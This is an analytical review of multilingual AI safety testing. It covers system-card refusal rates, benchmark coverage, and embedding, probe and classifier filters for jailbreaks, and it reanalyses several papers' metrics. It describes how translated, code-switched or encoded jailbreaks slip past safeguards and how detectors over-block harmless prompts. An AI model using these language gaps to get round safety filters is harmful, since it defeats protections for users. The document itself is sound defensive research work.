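AI developers report some multilingual tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests from 16 policy areas and counted how often its answer did not help with the harm. It also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counted refusals.

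| Setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| API, with no added instructions | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |

Developers use the API to run the model in their own software. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the model also receives standing instructions about safety. With those instructions, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 3.66% to 1.46%. Refusals of harmless requests became about five times as common but still affected fewer than one in 200.

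Each figure combines results from all seven languages. If Anthropic used the same number of harmful prompts in each language, an overall rate of 96.34% could mean 96.34% in every language, or 98% in six of them and about 86% in the seventh. In the second case, users of the seventh language would get harmful answers about seven times as often as everyone else. The margin of error that Anthropic reports (0.16 percentage points) applies to the average, so it does not rule this out.

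The results also provide little evidence about filters, because Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes. The prompts were direct requests, so the figures measure how the model itself responds when no jailbreak technique is used.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports tests of its safeguards against cyber misuse. One outside company spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed one of the test tasks. A second found no successful jailbreak in about 16 hours, and a third company's automated attacker completed none of the tasks in 150 attempts at each. The descriptions of these tests do not include the languages the attackers used, and the card's results for seven languages come from tests without the production safeguards.

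The Opus 5 percentages do not cover the models Anthropic has released since. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model's performance in longer conversations as about equal to that of Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, calls the single-request results slightly worse but basically fine.

### Whether the model or the filter fails

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, addresses this missing combination of tests in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. The Forum notes that safety can degrade outside English, but that it remains unclear whether the model, the classifiers around it or both are responsible.

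Yang and colleagues tested filters and Deng and colleagues tested models, and both found that what they tested can fail. But they tested separate systems, and neither result shows which part of a particular product is weak.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A product gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in English and 6% in Swahili. Assume that its filter and model fail independently. Two very different products could then have these results:

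| | Filter misses: English / Swahili | Model answers harmfully: English / Swahili | Harmful answers overall: English / Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 20% / 20% | 5% / 30% | 1% / 6% |
| Product B | 10% / 60% | 10% / 10% | 1% / 6% |

Product A's filter works at least as well in Swahili as in English, so its model needs better safety training in Swahili. Product B's gap comes from its filter, so it needs a better filter rather than more safety training for the model. Someone who can test only the finished product gets the same two numbers in both cases.

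The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, and reporting results by language instead of as one average. It also recommends checking automated judges in each language before relying on them, which the joint government test supports.

No company can test everything in more than 7,000 languages, so the Forum proposes full testing for a few, basic testing for more and a minimum standard for the rest. It proposes covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose a language that few customers speak. By that reasoning, the share of customers who write in English or French is a poor basis for choosing which languages a jailbreak filter covers.

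The Forum warns that attackers also work in languages other than English, but it does not describe a real case of misuse in which a prompt got past a safeguard because of its language. Its evidence, which comes from research and organised testing, shows that a gap exists but not how often people have used it to cause harm.

### Languages in published safety tests

A company that wants to measure its coverage needs suitable test prompts, and most of the available material is biased toward English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 concern safety and 10 measure general language ability. On the wider language gap in safety research, it cites work including Yong and colleagues' review of nearly 300 safety papers.

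Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the 10 ability benchmarks. Researchers can evidently collect material in these languages, but they have done so less often for safety. Collecting it is also expensive. AfriHate, which has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions.

Translation from English is cheaper than original writing by native speakers, and Mustafa and Wu identify it as the main source of test data. Eight of the 37 benchmarks consist entirely of text by native speakers, while 25 combine native, translated or machine-written material. Translation can introduce many errors. In the LinguaSafe benchmark, adding rewriting and human revision reduced the Bengali error rate from 71% to 12%.

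Even accurate translations can miss harms that depend on local culture. Mustafa and Wu point to FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark written around local values. Attacks against ChatGPT succeeded 53% of the time on FLAMES, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. FLAMES also used more adversarial prompts, so culture may account for only part of the difference.

Everyday language gets even less attention. Mustafa and Wu report that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks make no real allowance for dialect or code-switching. The count is somewhat uncertain because one author scored all the benchmarks, and when the other rescored 12 of them, agreement on this question was among the lowest. They then clarified the definitions and revised the scores. A few benchmarks could still be misclassified, but benchmarks that account for dialect or code-switching are probably scarce.

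Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measure how often a model or filter rejects harmless text. One of these, CSRT, tested filters that flag text that a language model predicts poorly. These filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

LinguaSafe found a milder version of the same problem in Claude, which was less vulnerable to harmful requests in Arabic and Thai than in English but more likely to treat harmless requests there as harmful. Anthropic's pooled figures could hide differences like these in both directions.

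A filter may support more languages than its published tests cover. DuoGuard's underlying model supports 29 languages, but the filter's published results cover only four, all high-resource. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), which tested filters that monitor AI agents, found the largest changes in Amharic, the rarest language in its set. English-only tests would have missed the effect in the small and open filters it examined.

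Mustafa and Wu found that only one safety benchmark, S-Eval, had reported use in production. Another 19 tested deployed products, released a filter that a company could deploy, or otherwise addressed practical moderation. The remaining seven were purely academic, and they included most of the benchmarks that treated local culture most carefully. A company can use them to find gaps in its filter, but it would still need harmless messages from its own users to measure how many the filter would block.

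## Experiments with embedding-based detectors

Training examples and test prompts are scarce outside English, so a filter that needed only English examples would be very useful. Embeddings are one possible way to build it. Developers train multilingual embedding models to give a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers, and paraphrases usually get similar lists too. If this holds for attacks, a filter that stores one English attack can also detect its German, Swahili and reworded versions without storing them.

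Some support comes from a related task, detecting toxic language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation for 1,600 languages, tests toxicity classifiers that take a multilingual embedding as input. A version trained without multilingual examples had an average AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages, compared with 0.85 for the version trained with them. The version trained without them scored only 0.62 in its worst language.

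Detecting jailbreaks is harder than matching translations. An embedding mostly reflects a text's topic, so a question about how burglars open locks and a question about how to stop them may have similar embeddings. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, a 2026 paper on a trained detector, also reports that jailbreaks in different languages tend to have embeddings that are far apart unless training brings them closer together.

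### The nearest-neighbour rule

A detector that compares each prompt with the nearest stored attack uses this score:

s(x) = max over known attacks c of f(x) · c

The filter blocks a prompt x if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold and s(x) is the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding f(x) and the embedding c of a stored attack. Every embedding is a vector of length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

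Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the rule. Suppose a filter stores the embeddings of two attacks, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, −0.8), and has a threshold of 0.66. The embeddings below are invented.

| Prompt | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of attack A | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.70 | Blocked |
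| Harmless security question | (0.68, 0.73) | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0.68 | Blocked |
| Unfamiliar harmful request | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.50 | Passes |

The filter catches the translation, but it also blocks the security question, which is about the same subject, and misses the harmful request, which resembles neither stored attack.

A threshold of 0.69 would let the security question through and still stop the translation, but only because the translation happens to score higher. To catch the unfamiliar request as well, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.50, which would block the security question again and probably many other harmless prompts. Otherwise, the developer would have to store a similar attack, which requires already knowing about one.

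### An English codebook tested on translated attacks

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, by Shirin Alanova and three colleagues, tests this rule on translated attacks. The researchers began with 15,237 English prompts labeled unsafe in a public collection. They removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed text, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two existing filters also flagged it as unsafe. The remaining 13,811 prompts form the stored list, which they call the "codebook".

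They took test prompts from four English collections and translated them into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, a small open translation model. The collections were:

- the public collection that also supplied the codebook, using a different part of it
- Safe-Guard, which mostly contains injections and jailbreaks that follow familiar templates
- JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on varied subjects
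- Aegis 2.0, a large and very mixed collection of unsafe content from NVIDIA

The main embedding model, BGE-M3, turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers. At a false positive rate of about 1%, it gave these recalls:

| Collection | English | Six translated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook's source | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-Guard | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

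Translation weakened the filter relatively little. On Safe-Guard it lost between 4 and 13 percentage points, and on Aegis 2.0 it did slightly better on translated prompts than on English ones. Results differed much more between collections. Where the filter catches only 3.3% of harmful requests in English, it fails because most of those requests are unlike anything in the codebook, not because of language.

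In these experiments, English examples carried over to translations of familiar attacks, as hoped. But harmful requests in general do not seem to occupy one region of the embedding space that a list of known attacks can cover.

The filter did far better on Safe-Guard, an outside collection, than on the codebook's own source. The harmless prompts may explain this, because a filter's recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on how many harmless prompts look like attacks. If the codebook's source has many such prompts, the threshold has to be very high to let 99% of the harmless prompts through, and the filter then misses more attacks.

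Alanova and colleagues report conflicting AUC figures for the translated Safe-Guard prompts, 0.85 to 0.88 in the main text and 0.98 to 0.99 in an appendix. The higher figures fit the other results better. For one Russian version, the appendix gives a threshold that catches 93.1% of attacks and flags 4.6% of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall, so the AUC must be at least 0.931 × 0.954, or about 0.89.

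The study did not include French, German or any low-resource language. It also did not compare attacks with their paraphrases, so it supports the argument for using embeddings to detect translated attacks but does not show whether they detect reworded ones.

### Different embedding models and thresholds

Alanova and colleagues repeated the tests with two other multilingual embedding models, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3. No model was best in every test. Jina had higher recall than BGE-M3 on every version of Safe-Guard, but BGE-M3 did much better on the collection the codebook came from. In one Chinese version of that collection, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of attacks, Jina 10.1% and E5 4.8%. On Aegis 2.0, none of the three caught more than 7.3% in any language.

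A threshold that suits one embedding model can be useless for another. The researchers suggest 0.66 as a single threshold for BGE-M3 in all languages. E5 gives even unrelated texts high similarities, so a threshold of 0.66 would block almost everything. On Aegis 2.0, E5 flagged 99% of the harmless Russian prompts even at a higher threshold of about 0.75.

A threshold of 0.66 does not suit BGE-M3 on every collection either. It keeps the false positive rate at roughly 1% to 2% on Safe-Guard. But on the codebook's source, even a higher threshold of 0.725 flagged 28% of the harmless English prompts, so 0.66 must flag at least as many. The thresholds that give a 1% false positive rate range from about 0.66 to 0.81 across the collections and languages.

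The recalls in the table above are therefore optimistic for a real product. They were calculated with a different threshold for each collection and language, chosen to give the target false positive rate on that same data. A company can't tune its threshold to each collection, because it doesn't know in advance which one its next prompt will resemble.

### The threshold behind the 96% reduction

In the study, successful attacks from the same source as the codebook fell by 96.2%, averaged over three target models and all the languages. But at a 1% false positive rate, the filter caught only 20% to 26% of attacks from that source, so the two figures can both be right only if they come from different thresholds.

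Alanova and colleagues do not state the threshold behind the 96.2%, but their results allow an estimate of how many attacks the filter blocked. For each target model and language, they report how many attacks succeeded and what share these were of the attacks that passed the filter. With Qwen3-4B and one Russian version, five attacks succeeded, which was 62.5% of those that passed, so eight of the 500 attacks passed. Across the translated versions, the number that passed ranged from 4 to 14, so the filter blocked 97% to 99% of the attacks.

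A threshold that loose also blocks many harmless prompts. In a separate test with the full codebook, the filter caught 98% of the English attacks from this source and blocked 80% of the harmless English prompts. On the translated versions, it caught 70% to 91% of attacks and blocked 29% to 55% of harmless prompts. Catching 97% to 99% of the translated attacks would require an even lower threshold, so the false positive rates that came with the 96.2% result were probably higher than these.

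The same calculation works for the other collections. The last column below comes from the settings in the appendices whose recalls match most closely.

| Collection | Fall in successful attacks | Translated attacks blocked | Harmless translated prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook's source | 96.2% | 97–99% | Probably more than 29–55% |
| Safe-Guard | 50.0% | About 69–77% | 0.1–0.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 43.7% | 48–70% | 32–46% |
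| Aegis 2.0 | 18.6% | 20–27% | 7–10% |

The 50% reduction on Safe-Guard is a better result than the 96.2%, because it added almost no false positives. The paper describes the reductions as substantial under strict limits on false positives, which is fair for Safe-Guard but not for the codebook's source or JailbreakBench.

On Safe-Guard, the filter blocked around 70% of the translated attacks but only half of those that would have succeeded, so the attacks it missed were more likely to work. With Qwen3-4B and one Russian version, 18.8% of all the attacks succeeded without the filter, compared with 31.0% of those that got past it. Missed attacks had the higher success rate in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language. Karne found the same pattern in other monitors, which mostly caught requests that the model would have refused anyway.

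Some rows in the figures for successful attacks may contain copying errors. On Aegis 2.0, the counts for Qwen and Llama are identical in five of the seven language versions, both before and after filtering, and two different models are very unlikely to match so often. The recalls and false positive rates do not depend on those counts.

### Larger codebooks

An obvious remedy for unfamiliar attacks is to store more attacks. Alanova and colleagues tested this in reverse, by running the filter with only 25%, 50% or 75% of the codebook. These are some of the results on the codebook's source:

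| Share of codebook | English: recall / false positives | Arabic (M2M100): recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.8% / 63.2% | 52.0% / 15.6% |
| 50% | 96.4% / 71.0% | 59.5% / 20.3% |
| 75% | 97.1% / 73.7% | 63.1% / 23.1% |
| 100% | 98.1% / 80.1% | 69.9% / 29.0% |

The detector scores a prompt by its highest similarity to any attack stored in the codebook, so adding an attack can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, expanding the codebook therefore blocks at least as many attacks and at least as many harmless prompts as before. In English, quadrupling the codebook raised recall by about 3 percentage points and the false positive rate by 17.

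The tradeoff was much better on Safe-Guard. Expanding the codebook from 25% to 100% of its full size raised recall on English attacks from 82.4% to 94.0%, while false positives rose only from 0.7% to 1.8%. In some of the translated Safe-Guard results, recall fell when the codebook grew from 75% to 100%, which cannot happen at a fixed threshold. The researchers presumably used a different threshold for the full codebook there.

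The table also shows that, with an English codebook, a single threshold blocks more harmless prompts in English than in any other language. English prompts tend to be closer to the stored attacks simply because they are in the same language.

### A classifier trained on embeddings

Storing harmless prompts as well as attacks lets a filter lower a prompt's score. Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA tried this in 2024 with 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. Their nearest-neighbour detector gave a new prompt the label of the closest stored example. It missed 12.0% of the jailbreaks in their test and flagged 3.1% of the harmless prompts.

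They also trained classifiers on the embeddings. The best was a random forest, which uses many decision trees to classify a prompt by comparing numbers in its embedding with set thresholds, then combines their results by vote. This detector flagged only 0.9% of the harmless prompts but missed 21.9% of the jailbreaks. The two designs therefore differ partly in how readily they block, and a comparison at the same false positive rate would have been more informative.

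The forest's results on outside collections differed enormously:

| Collection | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.4% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.2% |

JailbreakHub contains jailbreaks that people had shared online, while ToxicChat contains conversations, only a few of which are jailbreaks. The score on JailbreakHub may also be too high, because JailbreakHub comes from the same research project as the largest part of the training data, and the two could share prompts or at least templates. That would explain why the forest missed fewer jailbreaks in this supposedly outside collection than in its own test set.

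Switching to a different embedding model changed the detector's behaviour considerably. A random forest trained on the same data caught 70.3% of the ToxicChat jailbreaks and flagged 4.6% of the harmless prompts. On JailbreakHub it caught nearly all the jailbreaks but flagged 14.3% of the harmless prompts.

NVIDIA released the first version as a product. According to its model page, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* (2025), the company validated the detector on English prompts, and it may perform differently on other inputs. An embedding-based detector covers other languages only as far as its embedding model does, and developers have to test that coverage. The detector is now mainly of historical interest because NVIDIA no longer supports the packaged version, according to the catalogue page *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* (2025).

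### Blocking whatever is off topic

A filter for a narrow product can use examples of permitted questions instead of a collection of attacks. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested this for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 suitable questions to get a centroid. The filter blocks any prompt whose similarity to the centroid is below a threshold, so it can block an unfamiliar harmful request as long as the request is far from the permitted subject.

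The researchers built the filter from Japanese examples, then translated 34 off-topic queries into English to see whether the filter would still block them. They tried five embedding models and compared the centroid with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between suitable and unsuitable examples.

| Embedding model | Centroid: English queries blocked | SVM: English queries blocked |
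|---|---|---|
| BGE-Gemma2 | 100% | 100% |
| Multilingual E5 (instruct version) | 100% | 97% |
| BGE-M3 | 82% | 97% |
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese and English) | 79% | 97% |
| BERT (Japanese only) | 100% | 100% |

With only 34 queries, each one changes the score by about 3 percentage points, and a detector with a perfect score could still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

The last row suggests a more serious problem. A model trained only on Japanese probably handles English poorly, yet the filters that used it blocked every English query. They may have done so because English text looks nothing like a Japanese question about export controls, in which case they would also block legitimate English questions on that topic. Rzepka and colleagues did not test any suitable questions in English, so their results do not show whether the filters recognize the topic in both languages or reject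 all English text.

They also tested whether off-topic queries could get through by including vocabulary from the permitted field. They conclude that the centroid is more robust than the SVM, but this was true of only one of the five embedding models. With BGE-Gemma2 and the most added vocabulary, the centroid blocked all 336 queries in the larger test, while the SVM blocked 51%. The SVM blocked more with each of the other four models. With E5, for example, it blocked 68% and the centroid 9%.

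This approach makes sense for a chatbot with one subject. It does not suit a general assistant, whose permitted subjects include nearly everything.

### Reading the model's own representations

The detectors described so far all use a separate embedding model. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the embedding from inside the language model that will answer the prompt. Such a model processes text in layers, each of which produces its own list of numbers. Some layers represent a sentence and its translation almost identically, and the researchers look for the layer where this effect is strongest.

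They give each layer a "U-Score":

U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), where i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the layer's representation of an English sentence, lᵢ is that of its translation, and lⱼ is that of a different sentence in the other language. If the average similarity in one layer is 0.80 for translations and 0.30 for unrelated sentences, the layer scores 0.50. A layer with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 scores only 0.05. It barely distinguishes translations from unrelated sentences, so it would be a poor basis for a filter.

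In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 of 81 had the highest score. Verma and colleagues then trained a small classifier on that layer's output for 2,800 English prompts and their translations. They used 29 natural languages and eight artificial encodings for training, and kept another 24 languages and 12 encodings for testing. Averaged over four toxicity tests, the classifier was 73% accurate with layer 57, 64% with layer 10 and 59% with the last layer.

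The strongest rival in their tests was PolyGuard, a separate classifier that its developers trained on 17 languages. These are the accuracies:

| Prompts | OmniGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Low-resource languages | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| Artificial encodings | 73.1% | 21.3% |

OmniGuard's accuracy barely fell between high-resource and low-resource languages, as expected from its design. But PolyGuard was better in the high-resource languages, which matter most to a company whose current filter covers English and French. Much of OmniGuard's large overall lead on some tests came from the encodings. It also averaged 81.9% accuracy on languages and encodings outside its training data, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard trained further on the same 37 languages and encodings.

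Accuracy is a poor measure here because it is the same as recall on the several test sets that contain only harmful prompts. Two of these are MultiJail, where OmniGuard scored 94%, and translations of HarmBench, where it scored 89%. On three sets that mix toxic and harmless text, it scored 73% to 77%, slightly below PolyGuard each time.

Verma and colleagues do not report false positive rates, which are needed to interpret OmniGuard's accuracy on these mixed sets. In the Ukrainian set, for example, about half of the texts seem to be harmless, and OmniGuard classified 73.1% of the set correctly. If it caught 90% of the toxic half, it must have wrongly flagged about 44% of the harmless half. It may have caught less of the toxic half, since detecting toxicity is a different task from detecting harmful requests, and it would then have flagged fewer harmless texts too.

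A filter that uses the answering model's own layers adds almost no time, because the model has already done most of the computing. It also tends to work best in the languages that the model understands best, which are the languages in which an attacker is most likely to get useful help. But customers of a closed model cannot use this filter or other defences that read internal states.

### Harmless look-alikes and mixed languages

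Classifiers that read internal states are often called probes. In other studies, they do less well when the harmless prompts are hard to tell from harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. As with the codebook, a threshold set on one collection did not carry over to another.

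*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) shows that the choice of harmless prompts can also change conclusions about how well a detector works across languages. The study tested a probe trained in English on nine other languages, once with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, which are easy to tell from harmful requests, and once with harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones. With the second set, the probe's AUC fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones.

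A detector can therefore appear to work across languages because it has learned something simple, such as which subjects sound dangerous. Telling a request for help with a crime from a question about preventing it takes a finer understanding, which seems to carry over much less well to languages with little training text. The codebook study compared only widely used languages, and OmniGuard's tests did not separate harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from easier harmless prompts, so neither result rules out this weakness.

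Code-switching produced the worst results. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested probes on four models, using 1,000 mixed-language prompts per model, 100 for each of ten languages. The probes trained only in English had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.55, close to guessing. Retraining them on 6,000 examples in each of the ten languages lowered the average AUC by 0.006. Scores rose in 19 of the 40 model-language combinations and fell in the other 21.

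Adding languages to the training data did not help, but missing languages may not have been the problem. The probes did just as badly on the 100 items listed under English, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.58 before retraining. Other probes in the same study reached 0.87 to 0.89 on harmful and harmless requests from an outside source, so the method can work.

Wrong labels may also explain some of the probes' poor results. Llama Guard 3 labelled the mixed-language items as safe or unsafe, but it caught only about 60% of mixed-language attacks in tests by Yang and colleagues. If it made similar mistakes here, even a perfect probe would have scored badly. Li and colleagues would need labels from people who read both languages in each prompt to find out how much of the failure is due to the probes.

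## Experiments with multilingual classifiers

A multilingual classifier learns from labelled examples instead of comparing prompts with a fixed list of attacks. Its developers also need it to work in languages for which they have few or no examples. They can translate their English examples, adapt a language model that already handles many languages, train on a few well-resourced languages and rely on transfer to related ones, or translate every incoming prompt into English and classify the translation. Researchers have built filters with all four methods, and several report scores above 97%.

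### What an F1 score measures

Most of those scores are F1 scores. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of blocked prompts that are attacks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score also depends on how many harmless prompts the test contains. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 10,000 harmless prompts, a filter with 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate has a precision of 23% and an F1 score of 37%. On a test with 100 prompts of each kind, the same filter has a precision of 97% and an F1 score of 93%.

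Many safety tests contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, so a high F1 score on them is weak evidence that a filter will raise few false alarms in ordinary use. A filter that blocks everything gets an F1 score of 67% on an evenly balanced test and 100% on a test that contains only attacks.

### Training on translated attacks

MLJailDe, the detector in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, learns from English prompts and their translations into ten languages: Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Javanese, Malayalam, Marathi, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The researchers began with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and built the training set as follows:

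1. A language model translated each prompt into each language three times, then translated each version back into English.
2. The researchers discarded a version if its back-translation scored below 4 out of 5 for agreement with the original.
3. They also checked that each version still worked. A harmless prompt had to draw an answer like the original's, and a jailbreak had to draw a harmful answer.
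4. They kept the best surviving version for each prompt and language, if there was one.

About 1,960 of the 2,700 possible harmless translations (73%) and about 970 of the 2,700 possible jailbreak translations (36%) remained after the checks. With the English originals, the training set contained 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks.

The detector itself is a version of DeBERTa, trained with two objectives at once. One is ordinary classification, weighted so that an error on a jailbreak counts 1.8 times as much as an error on a harmless prompt. The other is a contrastive loss, which moves the embeddings of some prompts together and others apart:

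L = − Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ) ]

Here i is a prompt in the current training batch, P(i) is the set of other prompts in the batch with the same label, and p runs over that set. The index a runs over every prompt in the batch except i. The function s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

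Suppose a batch holds a Tamil jailbreak, a Swahili jailbreak and a harmless prompt. If the Tamil jailbreak's similarity is 0.8 to the Swahili one and 0.6 to the harmless prompt, the fraction in brackets is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88, and the Tamil jailbreak adds 0.13 to the loss. If its similarity to the harmless prompt rises to 0.9, the fraction falls to 0.27 and it adds 1.31. Training changes the embeddings to reduce the loss.

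The paper describes this as learning the intent behind a jailbreak, but the loss uses only two labels, so it pulls together two jailbreaks with unrelated aims just as it does two translations of the same one. The researchers also tried a version that pulled together only translations of the same prompt. It caught every jailbreak in the test, but with much lower precision.

The test used another 60 English prompts from the same collection. Google Translate put them into the ten languages and people checked the results, which gave 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts. The false alarm figures below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

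| Training data | Recall | False alarms (of 330) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6% | 1 | 19.1% |
| Unchecked translations | 98.5% | 17 | 96.7% |
| Checked translations | 97.3% | 1 | 98.5% |

Adding translated examples greatly improved the results, but the evidence for the contrastive loss and the weighting is much weaker. The 98.5% score came from the best of five training runs. The average was 97.3%, and some runs produced about ten false alarms instead of one. An ordinary DeBERTa classifier trained on the same checked translations without either technique scored 96.8%. That is half a percentage point below the average, which is less than the typical variation between runs. With English data alone, the ordinary classifier had much higher recall, 47.3% against 10.6%.

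Even the best run's score may be partly luck. The researchers measured F1 on the test prompts after each pass through the training data. It peaked at 98.5% on the 11th pass and was 91.1% on the 13th. The reported score matches the peak, which suggests that they chose the pass by its test score. If so, a developer without the test labels would do worse.

To test unseen languages, the researchers left one language out of training at a time and tested the detector on it. The average F1 score was 97.1%. Recall was at least 93% in nine of the languages but only 83% in Burmese, where the detector missed 5 of 30 jailbreaks. Most of the other languages had close relatives in the training data. Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam belong to one family, and Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi and Urdu to another. Javanese and Swahili had no close relatives in the data, but they share the Latin alphabet with English.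 One weak result out of ten cannot prove that Burmese scored lower because it lacked both advantages, but the 97.1% is mainly evidence about languages that resemble the training languages in some way.

MLJailDe also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same source as the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.5% without such training; the researchers only asked it to label each prompt safe or unsafe. It caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, more than MLJailDe, but wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the jailbreaks.

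### Adapting a multilingual language model

A developer can also start with a language model that already handles the target languages and train it as a filter. Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEALGuard* for English, Chinese and eight Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer and Lao. They chose SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model built for the region. Without further training, it caught only 15% of harmful prompts.

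They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W_new = W + AB

W is a table of weights with h rows and h columns. A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and h columns. In SeaLLM h is 3,584, and Shan and colleagues set r to 8. W therefore has 12.8 million entries, while A and B together have about 57,000, less than half a percent as many. Training A and B instead of W takes far fewer computing resources, and the model is less likely to lose its ability in the languages it already handles.

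Shan and colleagues collected 29,604 English prompts and used Google Translate to translate them into the other nine languages. They trained the filter on 5% of the prompts, set aside another 5% for tuning, and tested it on the remaining 266,444, counting translations. They kept all versions of a prompt in the same split, so no test prompt was a translation of a training prompt.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | F1 |
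|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49% | 91% | 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 96% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 45% | 36% | 40% |

Language explains only a small part of SEALGuard's lead. The larger Llama Guard caught 59% of ordinary harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, so it missed about four in ten even in English. OpenAI's filter dropped much further, from 60% to 29%. The smaller Llama Guard caught 45% in both cases, but its precision was 36% and about 36% of the test prompts were harmful, so it did no better than flagging prompts at random.

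Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from how Shan and colleagues assembled the test. The harmless prompts all come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the ordinary harmful ones all from BeaverTails, a collection built for safety research. A classifier trained on both can score well by learning to tell the two collections apart. Llama Guard had to apply its own definition of harm to prompts that other people had labelled.

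SEALGuard was trained on only five percent of the collection, about 1,480 English prompts, each in ten languages. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached almost the same F1 score (97.3%). The test is probably easy, since a small model trained on so few examples got nearly everything right.

Shan and colleagues applied nine known jailbreak methods to harmful requests, and SEALGuard caught more than 95% of the prompts from each method. But they added these prompts to the collection before splitting it into training and test sets, so the filter had most likely seen the same templates in training. Some methods disguise text as code or cipher, which a machine translator would probably garble or leave unchanged. Unlike the MLJailDe team, Shan and colleagues did not check that the translated jailbreaks still worked.

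### Training on a few languages and relying on transfer

Translating examples into every language is expensive, and for many languages the translations are poor. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a filter on 13 languages and report that it works in 100. The filter builds on XLM-R, an older multilingual model already trained on ordinary text in all 100, so the "unseen" languages were missing only from the safety training.

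To choose the 13 languages, Bansal and Mishra translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages, ran them through XLM-R and averaged the embeddings for each language. They then clustered these averages into eight groups and picked from each group one or two languages with plenty of text, including English, Spanish, German, Russian, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. They translated about 30,000 labelled examples from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 collection into the chosen languages and trained two versions of the filter, with 279 million and 560 million parameters.

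CREST's 13 training languages include Spanish but not French, so its French results are a useful test of transfer from a related language. Averaged over six translated test collections, the larger version of CREST had an F1 score of 86.1% in French and 86.3% in English. Llama Guard 3, which officially supports French, scored 84.1% in French. The small version of PolyGuard scored 86.6%, although the paper's text says that CREST led in French.

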